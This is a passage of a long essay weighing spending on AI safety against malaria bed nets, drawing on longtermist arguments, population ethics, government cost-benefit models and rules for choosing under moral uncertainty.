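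Greaves and MacAskill reply that a sceptic would have to assume unreasonable numbers. If there will be only 10¹⁴ future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that chance, then $100 saves 0.001 lives, fewer than it would save if spent on bed nets. Few people who have followed AI would now put the chance of catastrophe that low, but the share of the risk that $1 billion removes is much harder to estimate. Greaves and MacAskill list such cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest points of their case, along with our ignorance of long-run effects and the weight they give to tiny probabilities.

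On their figures, the case for reducing AI risk over distributing nets depends on counting later generations. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people alive now, reducing its probability by 1 in 100,000 would save 80,000 of them in expectation. Each life saved would cost $12,500, about three times as much as saving one with nets.

### Whether humanity would recover

Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, accept that all good lives count equally but question the demographic assumption in Parfit's comparison, which is that the survivors of a war that kills 99% of people would eventually restore the population to what it would have been without the war. That depends on what determines how many children people have.

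If culture determines family size, the survivors have as many children each as they would have had without the war, and the population stays 99% lower. The war then prevents 99% of future lives as well as ending 99% of present ones, so killing the last 1% makes a comparatively small difference. Recovery is more likely in a Malthusian model, where scarce land and other resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each and raise more children until the population reaches its old limit. In a third model, parents weigh the time they spend on children against the wages they could earn. The population partly recovers from small disasters, but after large ones it falls even further.

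If populations do not recover from deaths, saving lives now can also increase the population permanently. Alexandrie and Eden imagine a donor who buys bed nets for $5,000 per life saved and adds $40,000 of capital for each survivor, so that wages and family sizes stay the same. Spending $100 then adds 0.0022 lives to a population of 8 billion. If every later generation is larger by the same proportion and 10²⁴ people are still to come, the $100 adds about 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives. That is over 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemic preparedness and about a quarter of their figure for AI safety.

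Alexandrie and Eden do not recommend this package, which does so well only if their model of fertility holds indefinitely. That model also fits badly with the figure of 10²⁴, because Greaves and MacAskill get their largest numbers by assuming that people or digital minds fill whatever space and energy they can reach. Resources then limit the population, as in the Malthusian model, and a few extra people today make no lasting difference to its size. The objection is a bigger problem for Parfit's original comparison. Birth rates are now below replacement in most high- and middle-income countries for reasons other than a shortage of land, so we cannot assume that survivors of a disaster would fill the Earth again.

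### Whether it is bad for people never to exist

In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley imagines someone with $4,500 to give. The money could save a child from dying of malaria, and the child would live another 70 years. Or it could go to the Nuclear Threat Initiative and raise the chance that humanity survives this century by 10⁻¹⁶. If 10¹⁷ good lives would follow from survival, donating to the Initiative adds an expected ten lives of 70 years each, or 700 years in total. The most natural objection is that the child already exists, while the future people may never exist.

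On the total view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, so 700 years of good life count for more than 70, whoever lives them. Extinction is then a disaster if future lives would be good on the whole. A few theorists think extinction would be the better outcome. Roberts (2025) calls them antinatalists in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even for people who reject this view, the priority of preventing extinction may depend on exactly how good the future would be.

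The total view implies that, for any population of very happy people, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion and showed how hard it is to avoid. His argument starts with a group of very happy people. Adding an equal number elsewhere, who are less happy but have lives worth living and affect nobody, does not seem to make things worse. Making everyone equally well off, by raising the less happy group more than the others fall, then seems to make things better. There are now twice as many people, each somewhat less happy than the original group. Repeating these steps enough times leads to a vast population whose lives are barely worth living.

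Judging outcomes by average welfare avoids this conclusion but leads to others. Whether a couple should have a child would depend partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. If nearly everyone lived in torment, creating more people who suffered slightly less would be an improvement.

On a person-affecting view, we should make people happy but have no similar reason to create more happy people. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, supposes that everyone could choose to live for a thousand years by giving up having children. If everyone chose this, human history would end when they died. If an outcome can be worse only when it is worse for someone, this ending would not be bad, and violent extinction would be bad only for the people it killed.

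Parfit objected that our choices also determine who will exist. He imagines a woman who can either conceive a child now who will die at forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, her child has no complaint, because that child would never have existed if she had waited. Climate policy also determines who will exist, on a larger scale, because over a few generations it changes who meets whom and which children they have. A strict person-affecting view therefore implies that a ruinous climate policy is not worse for anyone born centuries later. Parfit concluded that existence can benefit a person even though never existing would not have harmed that person.

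Many people instead hold the asymmetric view that it is bad to create a miserable life but neutral to create a happy one. Parfit found this view unstable because, if fifty years of suffering are bad for the person who lives them, even though never existing would not have been better for that person, then a happy life can likewise be good for the person who lives it. Defenders can reply that a person who suffers has a complaint against whoever created them, while people who never exist have no complaint. Parfit granted that this reply has some moral force, but thought that, at most, it made our reasons to prevent misery stronger than our reasons to create happiness.

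Even if each happy future life counted for only a thousandth of a present one, AI safety would still save the equivalent of 0.1 lives per $100 on Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, four times as many as nets. Nets would save more only if the weight were below 1 in 4,000. Person-affecting views matter here because they give happy future lives no weight at all, or at least never require us to create them.

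### What survives on a person-affecting view

Greaves and MacAskill argue that work on AI can matter for the far future even if preventing extinction does not. After an AI takeover or under a permanent dictatorship, there may still be vast numbers of people or conscious AI systems, and work now could affect how well they live. Different people would exist in each possible future, so this argument requires a way to compare their lives. "Wide" person-affecting views do this by pairing each person in the smaller population with someone in the larger one and comparing their welfare. "Narrow" views compare a person's welfare only with that same person's welfare in another future, so on these views a dictatorship makes no one in the far future worse off.

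| View | Why extinction is bad | Far-future aims that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Total | People die, and all later good lives are lost | All of them |
| Narrow person-affecting | People die | Almost none |
| Wide person-affecting | People die | Improving the lives of a large future population |
| Person-affecting with the asymmetry | People die | Preventing a future full of misery |

A person who accepts the asymmetry therefore has a strong reason to prevent an AI dictatorship that tortures its subjects. She has much less reason to worry, for the sake of the far future, about an AI that kills everyone and then runs factories in a world with no conscious beings. The second case is ordinary extinction, which on her view even has the benefit of preventing any miserable lives that people might have led later.

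Ord thinks this makes little practical difference. He argues that nearly all plausible person-affecting views support saving future generations from an unrecoverable collapse, and that most things that threaten extinction also threaten such a collapse. Michael Aird, in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, replies that most lives after a collapse might be roughly neutral rather than miserable. If so, someone who accepts the asymmetry would have little reason to prevent a collapse for the sake of future generations, and would focus on preventing dystopias instead.

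### From what is best to what we ought to do

A donor can agree that funding AI safety does the most good and still deny that she ought to do it, just as someone can think that giving a kidney to a stranger would be best but not a duty. Greaves and MacAskill therefore add the premise that when the stakes are very high, we ought to choose an option that is close to best, provided that doing so violates no serious moral constraint and requires comparatively little sacrifice. They note that this resembles Singer's principle about preventing bad things. If they are right, a donor who buys malaria nets when she could do more good by funding work to improve the far future makes a moral mistake, even though she saves lives.

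In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the idea that high stakes make other moral considerations insignificant. He argues that a better AI policy would bring different people into existence instead of benefiting people who would exist anyway, which may weaken any duty to adopt it. Greaves and MacAskill reply that climate policy also affects who will exist, and most of the expected harm from warming falls on people who are not yet born, but governments clearly ought to act on climate change.

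Greaves and MacAskill offer other examples for people who refuse to add up small benefits. In one, a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could make only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects, but may still have had a duty to fight. Heikkinen does not think they have shown that non-aggregative views are mistaken. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. Bed nets do not save identified people either, but a non-aggregationist can still prefer them because each child has the stronger *ex ante* claim.

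### How much the present generation must give up

If the future matters this much, present people may be required to give up nearly everything for it. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* objects that longtermism requires sacrifices now because resources are limited. In an extreme example from Thornley, everyone alive could accept a life barely worth living to raise the chance of a long and wonderful future by one in a million. On the total view, we would have to do so.

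Diminishing returns would not soon limit the demand. AI safety spending could become 4,000 times less effective before bed nets did as much good on the estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, and 40 trillion times less effective on the main estimate. A person-affecting view avoids the demand, because it never requires us to make a large sacrifice merely so that extra happy people will exist.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that a moral theory can cap the sacrifice it requires, and that rich societies are far below any plausible cap. They also deny that long-term benefits would justify atrocities, because serious moral constraints may be close to absolute and there is almost always another way to achieve a similar benefit. These replies support spending more on the future than we do now, but don't settle how much more. Greaves and MacAskill are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the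 world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

As with Singer's argument, the objection has much less force for a donor who has already decided how much to give. But other people lose by her choice, mostly young children whom the nets would have saved. Showing that the donor herself gives up little does not answer their claim to be saved.

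## The case for reducing AI risk for the sake of people alive now

Someone can give no weight to future generations and still want to spend a great deal on AI safety. If AI killed everyone, it would kill the 8 billion people alive now, including the children who sleep under malaria nets. On this view, society must decide how much to spend to slightly reduce everyone's risk of dying, as governments already do when they regulate cars and power plants.

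### Covid and the price of a life

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many researchers think AI is more dangerous than that. In a survey of more than 2,500 researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

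Jones does not rely heavily on the comparison, since nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount to lose. People also knew that staying at home would protect them, whereas nobody knows of an equally reliable precaution against AI.

His main argument uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that is at least 5% of GDP a year. But these figures assume the whole risk is removed, and safety spending may remove only a small part of it.

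### Jones's model

In the model, a person divides income *y* between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. After a period of about ten years, humanity dies out with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

where u(c) is the welfare from consumption, V is the value of life after the period, and β discounts it for coming later. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does as much good whether it goes to safety or to consumption:

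u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this becomes

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × βV / (u′(c)c)

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. The last term is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. For an American it is about 180, which is $10 million divided by average yearly consumption of $56,000. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, which Jones considers low, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so he concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be optimal.

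The full model needs a curve for how risk responds to money:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

In Jones's baseline, the risk of AI catastrophe is 1% without any spending. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would lower it from 1% to 0.75%. The model gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years.

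| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
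| One future generation, as large as the present one, also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. One percent of American GDP is now more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now."

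The baseline result is hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million per life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers each person's risk of dying by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life. The discrepancy appears to arise because the model treats ten years of income as one unit but values a life at 180 times a single year's consumption, which makes spending on safety look ten times as cost-effective as it is.

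With consistent units, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. It becomes positive only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%, or if spending a year's GDP would remove about 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%. At an initial risk of 5%, the best amount is 8.3% of GDP. The simulations use the same formula, so they also overstate the best amount to spend.

There is still a case for spending more, because the baseline assumes that small sums achieve very little. In it, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by only about 1 in 9 million. Early money in a field of about a thousand people may do much better than that, even if nobody could usefully spend trillions. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls $100 billion a year "straightforward to justify". That judgment depends on how effective safety spending is, which he assumes rather than estimates.

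Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), calculate that removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction would be worth giving up 70% or more of yearly consumption. The figure is so high partly because survivors can expect an indefinitely long and prosperous life. They also assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption. If extra consumption loses value faster than that, people would give up almost everything to avoid the risk, or would prefer not to build the AI at all.

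### A cost-benefit test for governments

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same reasoning to a list of policies. They consider AI disasters, nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using published estimates, they put an average American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

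Their list includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the package would save about 180,000 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation used at the time, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

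About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025. The benefit to them alone is $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The 0.1-point reduction is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and they find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Of the roughly $320 billion they itemise, at most $10 billion is for work on AI, and nearly all the rest is for work on pandemics. They do not estimate how much of the reduction would come from the AI work.

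The pandemic measures would pass the cost-benefit test even if no pandemic ever killed billions. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. There has been no comparable AI disaster from which to estimate the benefits of AI safety in the same way, so a reader can accept the package and still doubt the AI part.

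### Why a democracy cannot use the longtermist argument

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but think democratic governments cannot base their policy on it. Many people reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. Longtermism would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive now. A government that followed it might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation and never leave. To pay for this, the government would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and most citizens would stop supporting it.

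A policy based on cost-benefit analysis avoids this because people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them. Shulman and Thornley argue that it would also reduce existential risk by almost as much. The best measures pass a cost-benefit test, and further measures add less because they overlap with those already taken. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation. The total risk is 1%. Halving either chance cuts that risk by half a percentage point, but halving the other afterwards cuts it by only a quarter of a point.

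This works for separate layers of defence, but a method for controlling very capable AI may be worth little until it is complete. A government that uses the ordinary test to decide when to stop could then miss most of the benefit.

Some measures, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild, do little for people alive now. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund these as far as citizens are willing to pay for them out of moral conviction. An average of $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. They want longtermists to persuade their fellow citizens to care more about the future, and not to press officials, even in private, for more than those citizens would support.

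### The donor's break-even

A donor who can help people anywhere faces a much harder test than the American government. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* gives a total of $427 million directed to programmes, which GiveWell expects to save about 86,000 lives. That is about $5,000 per life, and slightly too high, because the total includes grants with other main aims. At $5,000, $1 billion saves 200,000 people, so the cut in extinction risk that AI safety work must achieve is slightly smaller than for the $4,100 nets in Congo:

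200,000 ÷ 8 billion = 25 in a million, or 0.0025 percentage points.

American agencies value a life at $10 million or more. At $10 million, $1 billion has to save only 100 people. If the government counts only the country's 340 million residents, the break-even is

100 ÷ 340 million ≈ 0.3 in a million, or 3 in 10 million.

| Who is spending $1 billion | Price per life | Lives it must save | Required cut in extinction risk |
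|---|---|---|---|
| US government, counting Americans | $14.2 million | 70 | 0.2 in a million |
| US government, counting Americans | $10 million | 100 | 0.3 in a million |
| Donor, at the minimum GiveWell now accepts | about $10,000 | 100,000 | 12.5 in a million |
| Donor, compared with average grants for nets | $5,500 | 182,000 | 23 in a million |
| Donor, compared with all of GiveWell's 2025 grants | about $5,000 | 200,000 | 25 in a million |
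| Donor, compared with vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 286,000 | 36 in a million |

At $5,000 per life, the donor's threshold is about 85 times as high as the government's. She counts 24 times as many people, which favors AI safety, but she can save a life for a two-thousandth of the government's price. A project that is an excellent use of American taxes can therefore be a poor use of her money. A government that took the money from its foreign aid budget instead of its roads budget would face a test close to hers.

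Shulman and Thornley expect their package to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. A reduction of that size would save 5 million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. Their best guess is 0.5 points, which brings the cost per life down to $16,000, still about three times GiveWell's figure. The AI work alone could be much more cost-effective. If it cost $10 billion, it would match GiveWell's figure by lowering the chance of extinction by 0.025 percentage points, a quarter of the minimum reduction they expect from the whole package.

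A donor could also match GiveWell's cost per life saved by persuading a government to spend its own money. If each dollar of advocacy led to $16 of public spending on the package, she would match it even if the package cost $80,000 per life saved. This leaves out whatever good the public money would otherwise have done.

### Years of life and smaller catastrophes

Counting years of life instead of lives favours nets, because they mostly save young children, who might live another 60 years. *The Person-Affecting Value of Existential Risk Reduction* (2018), a post by Gregory Lewis, uses a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so an average person would lose 32.5 years if everyone died tomorrow. On those figures, the donor's break-even rises from 25 to about 46 in a million.

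The case for government spending also weakens if a year of healthy life is valued at less. When Shulman and Thornley value it at $100,000, the benefit of their package falls from $646 billion to $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At $50,000, an older threshold that American researchers still cite, the package as a whole would cost more than its benefits are worth, though they think many of its parts would still be worth their cost.

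Regulators have not settled whether a child's life should count for more than an adult's. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed in 2023 to value it twice as much, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi replied that there was "no sound rationale" for this, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

The break-even reduction in risk is also larger for a catastrophe that would kill fewer people. To match GiveWell, $1 billion must lower the probability of a catastrophe by 40 in a million if it would kill 5 billion people, and by 200 in a million if it would kill 1 billion. But smaller catastrophes may be more likely, and the same work may help to prevent several kinds, so a donor would need to add up the expected deaths the work prevents across all of them.

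Some AI catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, might kill hardly anyone. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observes that longtermists now seem to pay more attention to such risks than they used to. Preventing a permanent dictatorship would have no value in a count of deaths, but it could have value in a count of healthy years. If the dictatorship made life half as good for everyone alive, preventing it would be worth half as much to present people as preventing extinction, and the break-even would double. This would still leave out most of what makes a permanent dictatorship so bad for a longtermist, which is the harm to people not yet born.

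### Whether AI safety passes the donor's test

Lewis concluded that reducing existential risk was a good use of money for someone who counts only present people, but probably not the best. He assumed that the risk of extinction was 1% over a century, or 1 in 10,000 each year, and that $1 billion would remove 1% of one year's risk. His model gave a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200. That is better value than much of what rich countries spend on health care, but GiveWell's programmes cost about $83 per year of life saved, if saving a child costs $5,000 and gives that child 60 more years.

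People who think AI safety passes the test dispute his inputs. Someone who expects a 10% risk within twenty years puts the yearly risk at 50 times his estimate. If $1 billion still removes 1% of that risk, the cost falls to about $180 per year of life, and if it removes 3%, AI safety is cheaper than nets. When only people alive now count, preventing a disaster in 2030 is worth much more than preventing one in 2100, because most of them will have died of other causes by 2100.

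Some supporters imagine a project that costs as much as the Manhattan Project, about $26 billion in today's money. If it lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save lives at $325 each. But each $1 billion would then have to lower the risk by 385 in a million, nearly 40 times what Greaves and MacAskill assumed, and the example gives no reason to think it would. One commenter on Lewis's post, who had helped build an earlier model that put the cost at £2 per year of healthy life, now thought the true figure was at least ten to a hundred times higher.

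Sceptics add that the test applies to the next dollar spent. Suppose the first percentage point of safety costs $10 billion, and each further point costs ten times as much as the last. The first point saves lives at $125 each and the second at $1,250, but the third costs $12,500 per life. If others have already paid for the first two points, a new donor should buy bed nets, even though the earlier spending on AI safety was very cost-effective.

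Rich governments can therefore justify spending more on AI safety without counting future generations, provided the first few billion dollars reduce the risk even slightly. For a global donor, the case holds only if the risk in the near future is high and safety work is fairly effective. The case is much easier to make if she gives later generations some weight. If all of them together count for ten times as much as the present one, her break-even falls from 25 to about 2.3 in a million. She does not need to assume a future population anywhere near Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, which is 12,500 times the number of people alive today.

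Counting only people alive today can also favor developing AI faster over being cautious. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, wants AI to arrive sooner because he expects it to bring faster medical progress and much greater prosperity to billions of people alive today. In his earlier work on growth and risk, Jones found that people might accept a large risk of extinction in return for AI that halved death rates. People who are already old or ill may die while others make AI safer, and if only present people count, benefits to later generations cannot outweigh that loss.

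## The case for dividing resources under moral uncertainty

A donor may think a child at risk of malaria has the strongest claim on her money and still suspect that future generations matter as much as Greaves and MacAskill believe. Better evidence about bed nets or AI would not settle which moral view is correct, so she needs a way to choose while she is still unsure.

### Three ways to choose

Suppose a donor has $1 billion to give. She has 90% credence (degree of belief) in a "poverty view" that puts people alive today first, and 10% in a "future view" that gives future generations full weight. On the poverty view, spending the money on bed nets scores 10 and spending it on an AI safety grant scores 1. On the future view, bed nets also score 10, but the grant scores 1,000.

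She could act on the view she thinks most likely, which means buying nets. She would then buy nets even if the grant scored a billion on the future view. The rule also makes her choice depend on how she divides up the views. Someone with 40% credence in the poverty view and 60% in the future view would fund the grant. If they divided the future view into three versions, with 20% credence in each, the poverty view would become the most likely and they would switch to nets, even though all three versions favour the grant. In *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2020) call this rule My Favorite Theory and reject it, arguing that she should maximise expected choiceworthiness whenever she can.

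An action's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it on a given moral view. The donor multiplies each option's score on a view by her credence in that view, and adds the results:

Nets: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 10

AI grant: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9

Under the rule, the grant scores about ten times higher than nets, although she is 90% sure that nets are better. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend the rule by comparing moral uncertainty with uncertainty about facts. A walker who is 90% sure that a mushroom is harmless still leaves it alone, because being poisoned is much worse than missing a meal.

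*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) suggests that a donor who is unsure which moral view is right imagine a parliament where each view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. Suppose 90 delegates favour reducing poverty and ten favour AI safety. Under majority rule, the 90 could ignore the ten. The paper favours "proportional chances voting", in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning, so the ten have something to bargain with. If the parliament is deciding how to spend $1 billion, the delegates can divide it, with $900 million for bed nets and $100 million for AI safety.

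If results rise in proportion to spending, the three rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Nets | AI grant | Score on the poverty view | Score on the future view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest view | $1 billion | $0 | 10 | 10 |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | $0 | $1 billion | 1 | 1,000 |
| Proportional parliament | $900 million | $100 million | 9.1 | 109 |

The split achieves 91% of what is possible on the poverty view, but only 11% of what is possible on the future view.

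### Comparing the scales of two views

The figure of 100.9 depends on the assumption that a point on the poverty view is worth the same as a point on the future view. Each view only determines how good nets and the grant are relative to each other. Nets are ten times as good as the grant on the poverty view, and the grant is 100 times as good as nets on the future view.

In the example, the donor linked the two scales by giving nets 10 points on both. She could instead give the AI grant 1 point on both. Nets would then score 10 on the poverty view and 0.01 on the future view, and the expected scores would be 9.001 for nets and 1 for the grant. Nets now have the higher expected score, although her credences and the ratios within each view have not changed.

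For some pairs of views, one way of linking the scales is clearly more natural than the others. If the donor thinks a child's death is equally bad on both views, and is unsure only whether to add the value of later lives, she has a good reason to give nets the same score on both. Part of the dispute about population ethics takes this form, and the case for the grant is strong there.

Other views have too little in common to be added up in a shared unit. An example in Marginal Revolution's *The difficulty of cross-theoretical aggregation* (2015) combines 6% credence in maximin, which judges an outcome by its worst-off person, with 13% in prioritarianism and 27% in cosmopolitan utilitarianism. Someone who thinks it is simply forbidden to abandon a person she could rescue does not think of the wrong as a large number of points. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that different theories might still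 share a universal scale, but Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025) reports that many philosophers who work on the problem doubt it.

When two views have no common unit, the donor can normalise them, which means rescaling both by the same rule. The simplest method gives each view's worst option 0 and its best option 1. Suppose doing nothing is also an option and scores 0 on both views. Nets then score 1 on the poverty view and 0.01 on the future view, while the grant scores 0.1 and 1. If the donor has 90% credence in the poverty view and 10% in the future view, nets have an expected score of 0.90 and the grant 0.19.

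MacAskill and colleagues propose variance voting, which rescales each view's scores so that they are equally spread out. This also favours nets here. The grant would win only if the donor's credence in the future view were above about 49%, compared with 48% under the simpler method. Some views rank options with no measure of how much better one is than another. For these, MacAskill has proposed the Borda count, which gives an option a point for each option it beats on a view, weighted by the donor's credence in that view.

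Normalising prevents a view from determining the result just because its numbers are large. But people who put future generations first think much more is at stake on their view, and normalising removes that difference before the donor has considered whether they are right. Adding a third option can also reverse the ranking of the other two. Suppose the donor has 60% credence in the future view and uses the simpler method. The grant beats nets by 0.64 to 0.41. If a much better AI project becomes available, scoring 1 on the poverty view and 100,000 on the future view, the old grant's rescaled score on the future view falls from 1 to 0.01. Nets then beat the old grant by 0.40 to 0.05, although the donor has learned nothing new about either.

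Kaczmarek and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each view money instead of points. In their "moral marketplace", an imaginary representative of each view owns a share of the budget equal to the donor's credence in it. The representatives spend their shares separately unless they can find a deal that both prefer. If several deals would work, they choose the one with the largest product of gains:

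(gain on the first view) × (gain on the second view)

where each gain is measured from what would happen without a deal. This is the Nash bargaining solution, after the mathematician John Nash. Multiplying every score on the future view by ten multiplies all the products by ten, so the same deal wins. This also prevents fanaticism, where a tiny credence in a view with enormous stakes determines the whole decision. In the example, no deal would benefit both representatives, so the donor splits her budget 90 to 10.

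### Coefficient Giving's approach

Holden Karnofsky set out Coefficient Giving's looser kind of division in *Worldview diversification* (2016). He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. It may combine beliefs about morality, facts and how to handle weak evidence. Worldview diversification means putting significant, though not necessarily equal, resources behind each worldview that a funder finds highly plausible.

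Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, a more recent statement, describes four worldviews:

- Global Health and Wellbeing, which prioritises evidence, feedback and measurable gains, often for the world's poorest people.
- Global Catastrophic Risk, which covers unlikely events that could cause extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential.
- Scientific and Technological Progress, which emphasises improvements in research and innovation that build on each other.
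- Animal-Inclusive, which extends moral concern to other animals.

Coefficient Giving argues mainly that these worldviews may be incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be compared on a common scale. It does not think the value of saving a life today could provide that scale, because people with different worldviews disagree about what kinds of things matter, as well as how much. It therefore allocates money largely by how credible it finds each worldview overall. It acknowledges that incommensurability is controversial and that its approach will not maximise impact by any single standard.

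Incommensurability is a better reason to set aside money for future generations than for AI safety as such. Someone who wants to reduce AI risk for the sake of people alive now may have the same values as someone who pays for bed nets. The two then disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how much a grant would reduce the risk, and they can compare the options in lives saved, as in the break-even calculations above.

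Coefficient Giving also values the ability to change course. If it comes to favour one worldview, it will already have staff and experience in the relevant causes and can expand quickly. This is a good reason to keep a capable team in each area, but that does not require hundreds of millions of dollars.

Coefficient Giving also gives arguments against its own approach. With perfect information, it might find that one worldview leads to far better opportunities than the others, and it should then put all its money there. A philanthropist can also take larger risks than an investor, who diversifies partly to avoid ruin, because nothing comparable to bankruptcy happens to a philanthropist whose grants fail. In 2016 Karnofsky estimated that campaigns for farm animals did 10,000 times as much good per dollar as nets if a year of a chicken's life mattered as much as a year of a human's, and no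 good at all if chickens did not matter. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the two causes turned out to do about equal good. If one worldview seems 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1% chance that it is right could justify funding nothing else.

Karnofsky answered that further reflection might change his mind about any of the worldviews, and that, all things considered, he tended to think their expected value was roughly similar. He said he found this kind of uncertainty hard to model. Much of the case for diversification depends on the judgement that the worldviews are similar in expected value, which people who find the argument from future generations convincing have no reason to share.

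### Diminishing returns and moral doubt

A donor with no moral doubts may still diversify because the best projects in her favourite cause run out. Karnofsky guessed that for causes such as AI risk, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose a funder has ten equal shares to distribute among ten worldviews, and the first share does 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 unit in each of the others. Giving each worldview one share yields 5 + 9 = 14 units, while putting all ten into the best yields 5 × 2 = 10. If every tenfold increase in money doubles the good done, the funder does even better by giving about 53% to the best worldview and 5% to each of the others, which yields nearly 16 units.

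This reason for diversifying almost disappears when one cause is far better than the rest. If spending on the best worldview did 100 times as much good as equal spending on each of the others, it would get about 99% of the money. On Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as nets. If returns diminished at the same rate for both, a donor who accepted that estimate would spend about $7,000 of her $1 billion on nets.

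A donor with moral doubts may want to split her money even if returns never diminish. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who has 60% credence in a view on which giving to a deworming charity is five times as good as giving to soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a view on which the reverse is true. They think she should give 60% of her fortune to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens. If she instead maximised expected choiceworthiness, and the two views shared a scale, she would give everything to deworming, because each dollar she moved there would raise the expected choiceworthiness of her giving. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* concludes more generally that, without diminishing returns, a donor who maximises expected value should fund only the cause she expects to be best.

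The two reasons for dividing money lead to different decisions when circumstances change. If another funder promised to buy most of the missing nets, a donor who diversifies because of diminishing returns would move money to AI safety until the next dollar did equal good in both causes. A donor who gives each moral view a fixed share would keep 90% for the poverty view and look for the next best way to help poor people.

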